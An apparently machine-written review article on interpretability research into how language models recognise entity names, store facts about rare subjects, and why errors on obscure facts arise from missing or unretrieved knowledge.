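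Ferrando and colleagues applied ready-made autoencoders to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in sizes of 2 and 9 billion parameters. First they asked the models about 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and the team dropped the cases in between. Then they gave each feature a separation score at the last token of the name:

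`score = share of known names where active − share of unknown names where active`

A hypothetical feature active on 80% of known names and 15% of unknown ones would score 0.65. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown names.

In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked at about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The team repeated the work on the 9-billion-parameter model and Llama-3.1-8B, and the best features were also in the middle layers. One would expect a model to have finished processing the name by roughly this point and to have added much of its stored information about the subject.

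Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that worked for every kind of subject. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one, so a feature that recognised only basketball players would rank low. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. The "unknown" feature they found in the smaller Gemma model was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exist. The kind of subject therefore can't fully explain when these features are active, but it might explain part of KEEN's success.

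The team then tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | "Known" feature active | "Unknown" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 76% |

The models should have no facts about these songs, unless a few titles leaked into the training data early. The features are mostly correct, but in both Gemma models the "unknown" feature did not activate for nearly half of the titles. Songs often reuse common phrases or the titles of older songs, which may make a title seem familiar.

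### Changing what the model recognises

Researchers can also strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues did this in the chat versions of the models, which are trained to decline some questions they can't answer. They added the direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. When the team altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

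The "known" feature had a weaker effect. Strengthening it reduced refusals slightly in Gemma 2 2B and didn't reduce them in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, Gemma normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but strengthening the feature made it invent an answer. The feature adds a signal of familiarity but no facts about Wilson Brown, so the model has to make something up.

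These interventions added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and at higher strengths the model began to produce garbled text. The comparison with random features of the same strength makes it unlikely that disruption alone caused the refusals. But the experiment doesn't measure how strongly the same features act in ordinary use.

### Attention to the name

Models also attend more to familiar names from the position where they produce the answer. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Attention Satisfies*, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When they asked the models for basketball players' birth years, accuracy rose with the total contribution that attention carried from the name to the answer position.

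That amount could be small because the attention heads give the name little weight or because the name's hidden state contains little useful information. One can separate the two by looking at the attention weights alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a player's popularity from those weights, measuring popularity by the number of wiki pages linked to the player's Wikidata entry. The rank correlation was at least 0.65 in all three models.

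They then trained a simple classifier on the weights to predict whether each answer would be correct. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. Each figure is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Question | Popularity | Attention to the name | Model's confidence | Attention and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
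| Basketball player's birth year | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Film's director | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Song's performer | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Attention beat popularity on all four questions. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so the skew that hurt page views in the KEEN comparison doesn't matter here. But the attention classifier still had an advantage because it could combine 1,024 weights and learn which ones mattered for each type of question, while popularity is a single number. A stricter test would add attention to popularity and measure the improvement. Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined attention only with the model's confidence, and for three of the four questions in the table, the combination performed the same as confidence alone.

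In the two smaller models, attention weights from the first half of the network predicted most errors about as well as weights from the whole network, which means many wrong answers already differ from correct ones fairly early. But this correlation can't show whether weak attention causes errors or just accompanies them, and the researchers note that the models sometimes failed despite attending to the name.

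In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", Llama-2-7B attended mostly to "Oubre" and hardly at all to "Jr.", so Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the highest attention weight on any token of the name. Measuring enrichment only at the last subject token may be misleading for names like this, because a weak hidden state there may not matter much if the model can draw on an earlier one.

Ferrando and colleagues ran the causal experiment that earlier work lacked. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that normally extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature at the end of a known name reduced that attention, and strengthening the "known" feature at an unknown name increased it.

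The team compared each effect with those of ten random features. The "known" feature raised attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama-3.1-8B. The "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in the smaller Gemma model and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. A second "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 9B lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten.

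This complicates the idea that unfamiliar names produce errors because their hidden states lack facts. A hidden state might contain the right birthplace along with a signal that the name is unfamiliar. That signal could reduce attention to the name, and the model would then fail to extract the birthplace. Under the 1% rule, this error would count as an extraction hallucination, even though it was caused by how the model processed the name. Nobody has shown how often this happens in natural errors, but the possibility is another reason not to treat weak attention as proof of weak enrichment.

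### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model can recognise a name and still lack the fact needed to answer a question about it. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

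In this model, features that lead to a refusal appear to be active by default, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. Some of those suppressing features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan in a question about his sport. When researchers substantially reduced the suppressing features, the model declined to name a paper. If this explanation is right, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then guessed a plausible answer. The explanation is incomplete, because the interventions had to be strong, and activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

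A probe that estimates overall knowledge would be misleading for this question. The model's hidden state for Karpathy probably contains a lot about him, so a high KEEN score would be justified even though the answer was wrong. Such a probe would also miss errors like placing Obama's birth in Chicago, because the hidden state for Obama is rich. Ferrando and colleagues' definition of a known subject has a similar gap, since it counts a film as known when the model gets the director and genre right, even if the model cannot name the screenwriter.

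Hidden states later in the prompt can help predict whether a particular answer will be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features at the last position before the answer, where the model has processed the whole question. In the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, one feature was more active before a random wrong answer than before a random correct one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, this feature was active on passages about things that nobody had disclosed or established, such as the cause of a fire. The signal at the last position could reflect the missing fact as well as the unfamiliar name.

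Asking a model whether it knows a subject is less reliable than reading its hidden states. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the "known" feature shifted its answers towards "Yes", and strengthening the "unknown" feature shifted them towards "No", though only slightly for unknown subjects.

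### Familiarity or stored facts?

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the predictability of a name's tokens can't explain the "known" and "unknown" features. It was a possible explanation because the token "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry", whereas the last token of an obscure film title usually isn't. They compared each feature's activity with the probability that the model had assigned to the current token, using a large sample of web text, and found correlations that were all below 0.07.

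That control is weaker than it looks, because the features are so rarely active. The "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens. If a feature like this is simply on or off, its correlation with token probability is

`r = D × √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.077 × D`

where `D` is the difference in average probability between tokens with the feature on and off, measured in standard deviations. Even a difference of a full standard deviation, which is large, would give a correlation of only 0.077. The observed figure was 0.067. Real features vary in strength, so the formula is only approximate, but a small correlation here is compatible with a substantial link. A better test would compare known and unknown names whose tokens are equally predictable.

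No test of KEEN or the features has separated how familiar a name is from how much the model knows about its bearer. Such a test would need names that are common in training text but come with few facts, and rarer names that come with many. The first group could include people listed in thousands of film credits, which give little more than a job title. If KEEN gave them high scores while the model failed questions about them, the probe would be detecting familiarity. Low scores would be much better evidence that it detects how much the model has loaded about a subject.

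## Why rarely mentioned subjects get weaker representations

In ordinary training data, a famous person's name appears more often than an obscure one's, in more varied texts and alongside more facts. Any of these differences could explain why a model adds more information to its representation at the end of the famous name. To separate their effects, several teams have trained models from scratch on text about invented people, controlling which facts appear, how often and in what wording.

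*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention both its subject and its answer. It estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents. Models have grown a lot since then, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes persistent failures on rarely mentioned facts. Document counts can't show what goes wrong inside the model.

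### Memorising a text without attaching the facts to the name

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography that gave the facts in a fixed order and used the full name once, then pronouns. The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on these biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, and tested it on the other half.

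The model had memorised the biographies, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters that saw each person 1,350 times still scored close to zero.

Changing how the texts presented the same facts made a huge difference:

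| Biographies for each person | Test questions answered correctly | Employer readable before the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The last column comes from a probe used to predict the start of the employer's name at a point in the biography where the model had processed the person's name but none of the facts. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%.

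Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a fixed sentence order lets the model link the employer to the details that precede it instead of to the name. "Meta Platforms", for example, always comes after the person's birth on 2 October 1996 in Princeton and communications studies at MIT. If the employer sometimes comes first, the model has to predict it from the name alone. Shuffling each person's sentences only once didn't help (4.4%), so the order has to vary among texts about the same person. Repeating the full name in every sentence also worked, raising the figure in the last column from 5.5% to 98.1% with five wordings in a fixed order.

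In a second test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's name and trained a nearly linear probe to read the six facts from the last layer. The probe's accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions.

A model can store a fact and reproduce it when completing the original text, yet fail to produce it when given only the subject's name. Enrichment would then be weak even though the model had learned the subject's facts. Obscure people seem especially prone to this, because someone with a single web page is described in only one wording and one order, however many times the model trains on that page.

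The probe used the last layer at a marker placed after the name, whereas enrichment happens mostly in early and middle layers at the name's last token. The probe's success therefore doesn't show where the model retrieved the employer. Its failures are more informative because they suggest that the whole network couldn't retrieve the employer from the name, at least in a form that a simple probe can detect.

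When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training data, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Web text contains many questions and answers, so total failure of this kind is probably unusual in real models.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1" also added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the training data. This raised accuracy on people with a single biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed and the model was fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and to have done the same for everyone else. Replacing the celebrities with general English text didn't help, so the benefit may be small for subjects whose texts look nothing like those about famous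 ones.

### When the facts arrive

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a small model (44 million parameters, eight layers) through training on similar biographies. Every sentence gave the person's full name, the sentences came in random order, and the model never saw the same biography twice. They tested it on sentence patterns it hadn't seen for that person, so reciting memorised text wouldn't help.

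They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal guesser who knows how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. For a birthplace drawn evenly from 800 cities, the guesser's loss is

`−ln(1/800) ≈ 6.7`

The model went through three stages:

1. It quickly learned the range of possible answers, and its loss fell to the guesser's level.
2. Its loss stayed there for a long time. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
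3. It began to learn facts about individuals, and its loss fell below the guesser's.

During the plateau, the attention sublayers were learning to attend to the name when predicting an answer. To test whether this was the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention weights of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Attention weights from very early in training made learning slower than untrained ones did, probably because at that stage the model was attending to the words for the relation and ignoring the name.

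They argue that until attention connects the answer to the name, the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant tokens, so the MLP sublayers at the name learn little from it. If that's right, enrichment depends on extraction during training, even though enrichment happens first when the model answers a question.

This order is compatible with the training snapshots from Yu and colleagues, even though upper attention in those snapshots learned to pick out right answers only after the lower MLPs had mostly finished improving. Zucchet and colleagues measured which tokens attention focuses on, while Yu and colleagues measured whether its output favours the right answer, which can't happen until the MLPs supply that answer.

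Confident errors began soon after the plateau ended. Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 people who weren't in its training data, and its loss rose above the guesser's. If the model gave the right city a probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, its loss would be 9.2 instead of 6.7. The model had started concentrating too much probability on wrong cities. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had seen in training, which fits the higher entropy that Cheang and colleagues found when models answered questions about obscure people.

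Weak enrichment led to confident mistakes, as it did with Saynova and colleagues' invented names. The experiment doesn't show which wrong city the model will choose or why, and Zucchet and colleagues don't determine which of the training names influence the answer.

### Rare people among common ones

To imitate differences in fame, Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others in the training data. A moderate imbalance shortened the plateau because the model could learn which parts of the text to attend to from the people who appeared most often. But it also slowed the learning of facts about the rarest people. A greater imbalance worked best when there were more people to learn about or less time for training.

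In one run, 8,000 celebrities were each eight times as likely to appear as any of the other 120,000 people. From the published settings, this works out to about 89 biographies per celebrity and 11 per other person. The model answered correctly for the celebrities but only about half the time for the others. Everyone had the same number of facts and the same variety of wording, so frequency alone produced the gap in accuracy.

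How well a model learns about a subject depends on the rest of its training data as well as on how often the subject appears. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model's accuracy stayed near zero even after each person had appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy rose steadily only when biographies made up more than about 30%.

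Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity reduces its loss most by storing what is useful most often, and general patterns of English are useful in almost every sentence. A fact about one person has to be useful often enough, relative to everything else, to justify the capacity it takes up. As this account predicts, they found that learning drops off suddenly below a threshold frequency rather than declining gradually, and that the threshold is lower for larger models, which have capacity left over once they have learned the common patterns.

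A model might learn about more people if its training data covered fewer of them. When Gu and colleagues removed some biographies at random, the rest appeared more often in the same share of the training text, and the model memorised significantly more in total.

The contrast between 11 biographies and 3,000 is partly due to other differences, including the number of people. Still, it shows that no fixed number of mentions is enough for every model. It is less clear how far the thresholds apply to fame, because all the people in this dataset were equally rare. In real text, the most famous people could pass the threshold while others in the same dataset stay below it.

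### How often subject and answer appear together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a frequency threshold in models trained on real text. They tested whether one simple formula could take the model from a subject to its answer for a whole relation, such as a country's capital:

`o ≈ W s + b`

Here `s` is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, and `o` is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix `W` and vector `b` are the same for every subject in the relation, and the team estimated them from eight examples. To check the formula, they used it to edit a subject's hidden state and counted how often the model's answer changed as intended. For example, editing the hidden state for "Miles Davis" might make the model complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar"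 instead of "trumpet".

They then counted how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training text. The table gives the average count above which the edits worked more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Average number of times subject and answer occur together |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The Allen Institute for AI, which made the two OLMo models, has published their training data and intermediate versions, so Merullo and colleagues could check whether the stage of training mattered. It didn't seem to, because relations with enough joint mentions already followed the formula early in training. The success of the edits correlated at 0.82 with the count of joint mentions, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the answer. So a relation can be hard to read from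 a name even when the name is common.

The smaller OLMo model seems to need more examples, but three models aren't enough to establish an effect of model size, and GPT-J was trained on different data.

These thresholds are averages over all the subjects in a relation, so OLMo-7B may learn where a company is based from fewer than 1,000 mentions of the company with its headquarters. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples. The edits worked in only 44% of cases. A model can therefore recall a fact even when this formula can't be used to extract it from the subject's representation.

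The formula also covers everything between the subject's hidden state and the answer, so an edit could fail because of weak enrichment or because of complicated processing in later layers. Merullo and colleagues could fit the formula about as well to examples the model got wrong as to those it got right, which suggests that it describes how the model handles a relation more than what the model has retrieved about each subject. They make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining the models on data with different counts.

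### How many facts fit

A model could also lack the capacity to store every fact. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects other estimates, including one of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites a much less optimistic estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata in 100 passes through the data would take around 1,000 billion parameters.

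By the estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the model in the 2023 biography experiment should have had plenty of space for the facts it failed to attach to names. Choosing one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. The birth date, university, degree subject and employer bring the total to about 47 bits per person, and the name takes about 27 more. For 100,000 people, that comes to 7.4 million bits. The model had 124 million parameters, which should hold 248 million bits, over 30 times as much.

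Work on MLP sublayers suggests that a stored fact can become hard to use well before the sublayer reaches its storage capacity. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats an MLP as a table that maps the vector for a name to the vector for an answer. The entries share the same weights, so looking up one name also partly activates the entries for similar names.

Suppose an MLP stores the record labels of two made-up singers, Lena Marsh (Decca) and Lena March (Columbia), whose name vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9. In the version that Garcia and colleagues analyse, each entry's strength is roughly the square of its similarity to the incoming vector. With invented similarities for the distorted case, the scores are:

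| Incoming vector | Decca | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly Lena Marsh | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Lena Marsh, slightly distorted | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The MLP has stored the right label, but a small error in assembling the name makes it return the wrong one. The gap between the right answer and its closest rival, which the researchers call the margin, determines how much distortion the lookup can tolerate. For name and answer vectors spread evenly in all directions, they show that

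`smallest margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (m d))`

where `F` is the number of facts, `m` is the width of the MLP, `d` is the length of the hidden state and `C` is a constant. If the subtracted term is 0.4, the guaranteed margin is 0.6. With four times as many facts, that term slightly more than doubles, and the guaranteed margin falls below 0.2. Clustered vectors generally make things worse.

Garcia and colleagues tested this by placing an MLP that already stored a set of facts inside a one-layer transformer. The MLP answered every query correctly on exact inputs once all the margins were above zero. The full transformer kept making mistakes until the margins were larger, because its attention sublayer passed slightly distorted inputs to the MLP.

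*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, an earlier paper from the same group (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), describes a related trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how easily a transformer can use them. In a companion article, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, the team explains that spacing the answer vectors further apart made room for more facts but made the MLP harder to use. These networks were small and purpose-built, whereas a large model spreads its facts over many layers. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats attention weights as a store of facts too.

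Crowding alone doesn't explain why rare subjects do worse, because the formula gives every fact equal strength. The explanation also needs something like Gu and colleagues' account, in which training devotes more capacity to what appears more often. The two effects plausibly combine, so that a rare name gets a weak entry, which similar but more common names can then obscure. None of these experiments tests this directly.

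### What invented biographies leave out

The invented names are much easier to process than many real ones. Zucchet and colleagues built them from lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames, all among the most common in the world. Every part of every name therefore appears constantly in training, and the model only has to learn the combinations. With a name like Pietro Mennea, whose pieces rarely occur together, the model could fail at an earlier step, and these experiments can't detect that kind of failure.

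Most of the facts are also independent of the name and of each other. This stops a model from guessing answers from the sound of a name, but such guesses produce many right and wrong answers in real use. Allen-Zhu and Li had a Llama model write more realistic biographies, and the celebrity effect persisted (accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%), but the underlying facts were still random.

In synthetic training data, an invented celebrity has the same five or six facts as everyone else, repeated more often, while a real celebrity has thousands, scattered through news reports, passing mentions and contradictory gossip. Probes of real subjects haven't separated a model's familiarity with a name from the facts it has stored about that person. Controlled training could do this by showing a model some names often with one fact each, and others rarely with many facts each.

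None of the biography experiments measured enrichment the way studies of trained models do. Allen-Zhu and Li probed the last layer, while Zucchet and colleagues inferred what happens at the name from attention weights and the model's answers. Researchers could test directly whether rarer names get weaker enrichment, all else being equal, by applying the logit lens at each layer to the last subject token for people a model had seen 10, 100 or 1,000 times.

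## Whether the missing attributes were never learned or not retrieved

If the hidden state at the end of the hypothetical singer Lena Marsh's name lacks her record label, "Decca", the model may never have learned the label, or it may have learned it but failed to retrieve it for this prompt. Internal measurements alone can't distinguish these cases, because a hidden state shows only what the network computed from one text.

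*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes asking the same question in other words, which can help show whether the model learned the fact. If the model answers "Decca" to any version, it has learned the fact and uses it inconsistently. If it never does, the fact may be absent from the weights or stored where no question retrieves it, and the test can't distinguish between these cases.

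Both kinds of error occur. *HACK* (2025) checked what each model knew by looking at its most probable answer and random samples of its other answers. In several models and datasets, it found some errors where the model had the relevant knowledge and others where it didn't. Researchers disagree about how common each kind is, particularly for obscure subjects.

### Giving the model the original text

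Calderon and colleagues use an unusually strong hint, the text in which the fact probably appeared during training. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One comes from the page on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To find out whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the page up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. In a second task, the passage ends with a direct question about the bassist. The model responds to each task eight times, and another language model grades the answers:

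`g = correct / (correct + incorrect)`

The calculation of g leaves out vague and partly right answers, so with five correct answers, two incorrect and one vague, g is 5/7, or about 0.71. The fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on either task.

The test for knowing a fact is stricter. Without seeing the passage, the model must score above 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions, two asking for the band's bassist and two asking for the bassist's band. Calderon and colleagues asked these questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They ran the encoding tasks only without thinking, to give the model less chance to work out the fact.

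They tested 13 models. The table shows six of them, with the last two columns calculated from the published results:

| Model | Facts encoded | Facts known without thinking | Share of unknown facts that the model never encoded | Share of encoded but unknown facts that thinking recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 7% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 12% | 64% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 37% | 21% |
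| Gemma3-12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 64% | 11% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 86% | 4% |

The smallest Gemma model mostly fails on facts it never encoded, whereas Gemini-3-Pro mostly fails on facts it did encode. Larger Gemma models encode far more facts, but they don't recall all the additional ones. Facts that the model encoded but didn't know made up about 14% of the whole set at 1 billion parameters and 40% at both 12 and 27 billion.

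The high encoding rates partly reflect the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that even small models were likely to have encoded, and they took every fact from a Wikipedia page. A singer who appears only on one fan site wouldn't be in the sample. The 98% therefore doesn't estimate how much Gemini-3-Pro learned from its training data as a whole.

### Popular and obscure pages

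The team compared popular and obscure subjects using facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the pages. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages but only 63.3% of those from obscure ones. These rates imply that, of all the facts from obscure pages, the model had failed to encode 5.5% and had encoded but couldn't recall about 35% without thinking.

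The gap in recall was substantially larger than the gap in encoding for ten of the thirteen models. The exceptions were the Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. For models of that size, a lack of knowledge remains a large part of the problem with obscure subjects. Page views are also only a proxy for how often a page's facts appear in training data.

The bigger difficulty for weak enrichment is that half of the knowledge test reverses the fact, naming the attribute and asking for the subject. When a question names Bobby Paterson and asks for his band, the relevant hidden state is at the end of "Paterson", so a model could retrieve everything about Love and Money at the band's name and still fail the question.

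GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%, but it got all four right for only about 65%. It therefore failed to get from the page's subject to the attribute for about 17% of these facts, roughly half the failure rate on all four questions together. The popularity comparison also combines both directions. For an obscure page, a reverse question often requires the model to produce the obscure name, which could be hard even if the model has no trouble recalling facts about that subject when given its name.

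Multiple-choice tests suggest that the models have usually stored some link in both directions. Given four options, nine of the thirteen models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. But it's easier to recognise a name than to produce it, and a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options without knowing the right one.

### Recovery by thinking

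In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't otherwise know, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. In Gemini-3-Pro, thinking raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for obscure pages and 11.3 for popular ones.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking makes the answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right.
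- The model infers the answer from other facts it has stored.
- The intermediate text helps the model retrieve the fact itself.

Thinking made these models right more consistently, so more varied answers can't be the main explanation for them. More varied answers may explain the results for the Gemma models, which aren't specially trained to reason and wrote out their reasoning only because they were prompted to. They became more likely to produce at least one correct answer but less likely to be right consistently.

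The researchers favour retrieval over inference as the explanation because the questions need no chain of reasoning. That's plausible, but a model that has encoded one fact from a page has probably encoded related facts too, which would make inference easier. The researchers acknowledge that inference could explain part of the difference between encoded and unencoded facts.

Even if thinking does help retrieval, its success wouldn't show which step had failed. The model can't add to the hidden states of a question it has already processed, but it can write the band's name again, together with "Glasgow" or the names of other members. Each new word gets its own hidden state, and the answer may come from one of those. Thinking could therefore recover either a fact that the model failed to load at the original name or one that it loaded there but failed to extract.

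### What the original text shows about the name

If a model completes the passage correctly but fails an ordinary question, it's hard to argue that it never learned the fact. It could have guessed from the passage, although the team tried to exclude guessable answers. But completing the passage doesn't show that the model can retrieve the fact from the subject's name. It may have memorised the passage without linking the fact to the name, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies. For example, the three musicians listed just before "bassist" may prompt "Bobby Paterson" more strongly than the band's name does.

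The passage opens with the band's name, "Love and Money", so the hidden state at the end of that first mention depends only on the name and any instructions before it. The rest of the passage can help only through the hidden states at later words, including any repeat of the name. A model can therefore pass the encoding test even if its hidden state at the first mention contains very little about the band.

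Failing the test doesn't prove that the fact is missing, either. For 3.2% of all facts, GPT-5-mini failed both encoding tasks but answered correctly with thinking. It may have inferred these answers, or the encoding tasks may have missed some facts it had stored.

The Gemma models would allow a more direct test because their weights are public. Researchers could look for the answer in the hidden state at the last subject token for three groups of facts: those Gemma3-27B encodes but can't recall in direct questions, those it hasn't encoded, and those it knows. If the answer is missing there for the facts it encodes but can't recall, the model is probably failing to retrieve it at the subject. If the answer is present, the failure happens later in the computation.

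### The case for missing knowledge

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, conclude instead that the errors they studied on obscure subjects came from missing knowledge, and that the models weren't suppressing answers they had learned. They gave 200 questions from SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions, to three models: ALLaM-2-7B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then based further claims on it. When they asked each question again on its own with a fixed new wording, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly.

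The low number of correct answers rules out the possibility that the models could easily answer the question but went wrong in a longer response. It doesn't show that the facts were absent from the weights, because a model that had encoded all 111 facts but couldn't recall them would also fail almost every question. Sadi and colleagues tried one new wording and didn't give the models any original text to complete.

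Another part of the experiment gives somewhat better support for the view that the attributes were never learned. The researchers replaced the first wrong fact in each answer with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. If the models had stored the right answer along with related facts, one might expect the correct fact to help more. But the comparison covers only 97 answers, and a model might know who won a prize without knowing anything else about the winner.

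The team also compared Pythia-2.8B with Mamba-2.8B, which was trained on the same text but uses a different mechanism in place of attention. Each answered only 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly. The equal scores don't rule out attention as a cause of failed recall, because with so few correct answers, neither model had much room to do worse. Mamba also has to carry information from the name to the answer, so it could fail at that step too.

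In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, focusing on errors to which a model assigned an average token probability of at least 95%. Such errors were rare before post-training, the stage that turns a basic language model into an assistant, and 10 to 35 times as common afterwards. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768 out of 22,267 questions.

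Huang and colleagues took a sample of these errors and checked how highly the first token of the right answer ranked at the position where the model began its answer. PopQA contains many obscure subjects, while TriviaQA's trivia questions are mostly about better-known ones.

| Model and questions | Median rank of the right answer | Right answer in the top 5 | Right answer in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
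| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16 | 28.1% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 55.8% | 93.7% |

The team interprets the lower ranks on PopQA as gaps in the models' knowledge. The ranks clearly differ between the two sets, but a median rank of 42 is still high in a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. The top 100 is about 0.3% of that vocabulary, a much stricter limit than Yu and colleagues' 1% rule. As with that rule, some answers may rank highly only because they are common.

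The ranks also come from the answer position, not the name. If "Decca" ranks 5,000th there, the model may have loaded it at "Marsh" but failed to extract it at the answer position.

Huang and colleagues also cite linear probes as evidence that the hidden states don't retain the right answer. But they trained those probes to distinguish confident correct answers from confident wrong ones in Mistral-7B, not to find the right answer. The probes ranked a correct case above a wrong one 73% to 82% of the time. A probe could do this by detecting an unfamiliar name, whether or not the hidden state contained "Decca", so the result doesn't show that the right answer was absent.

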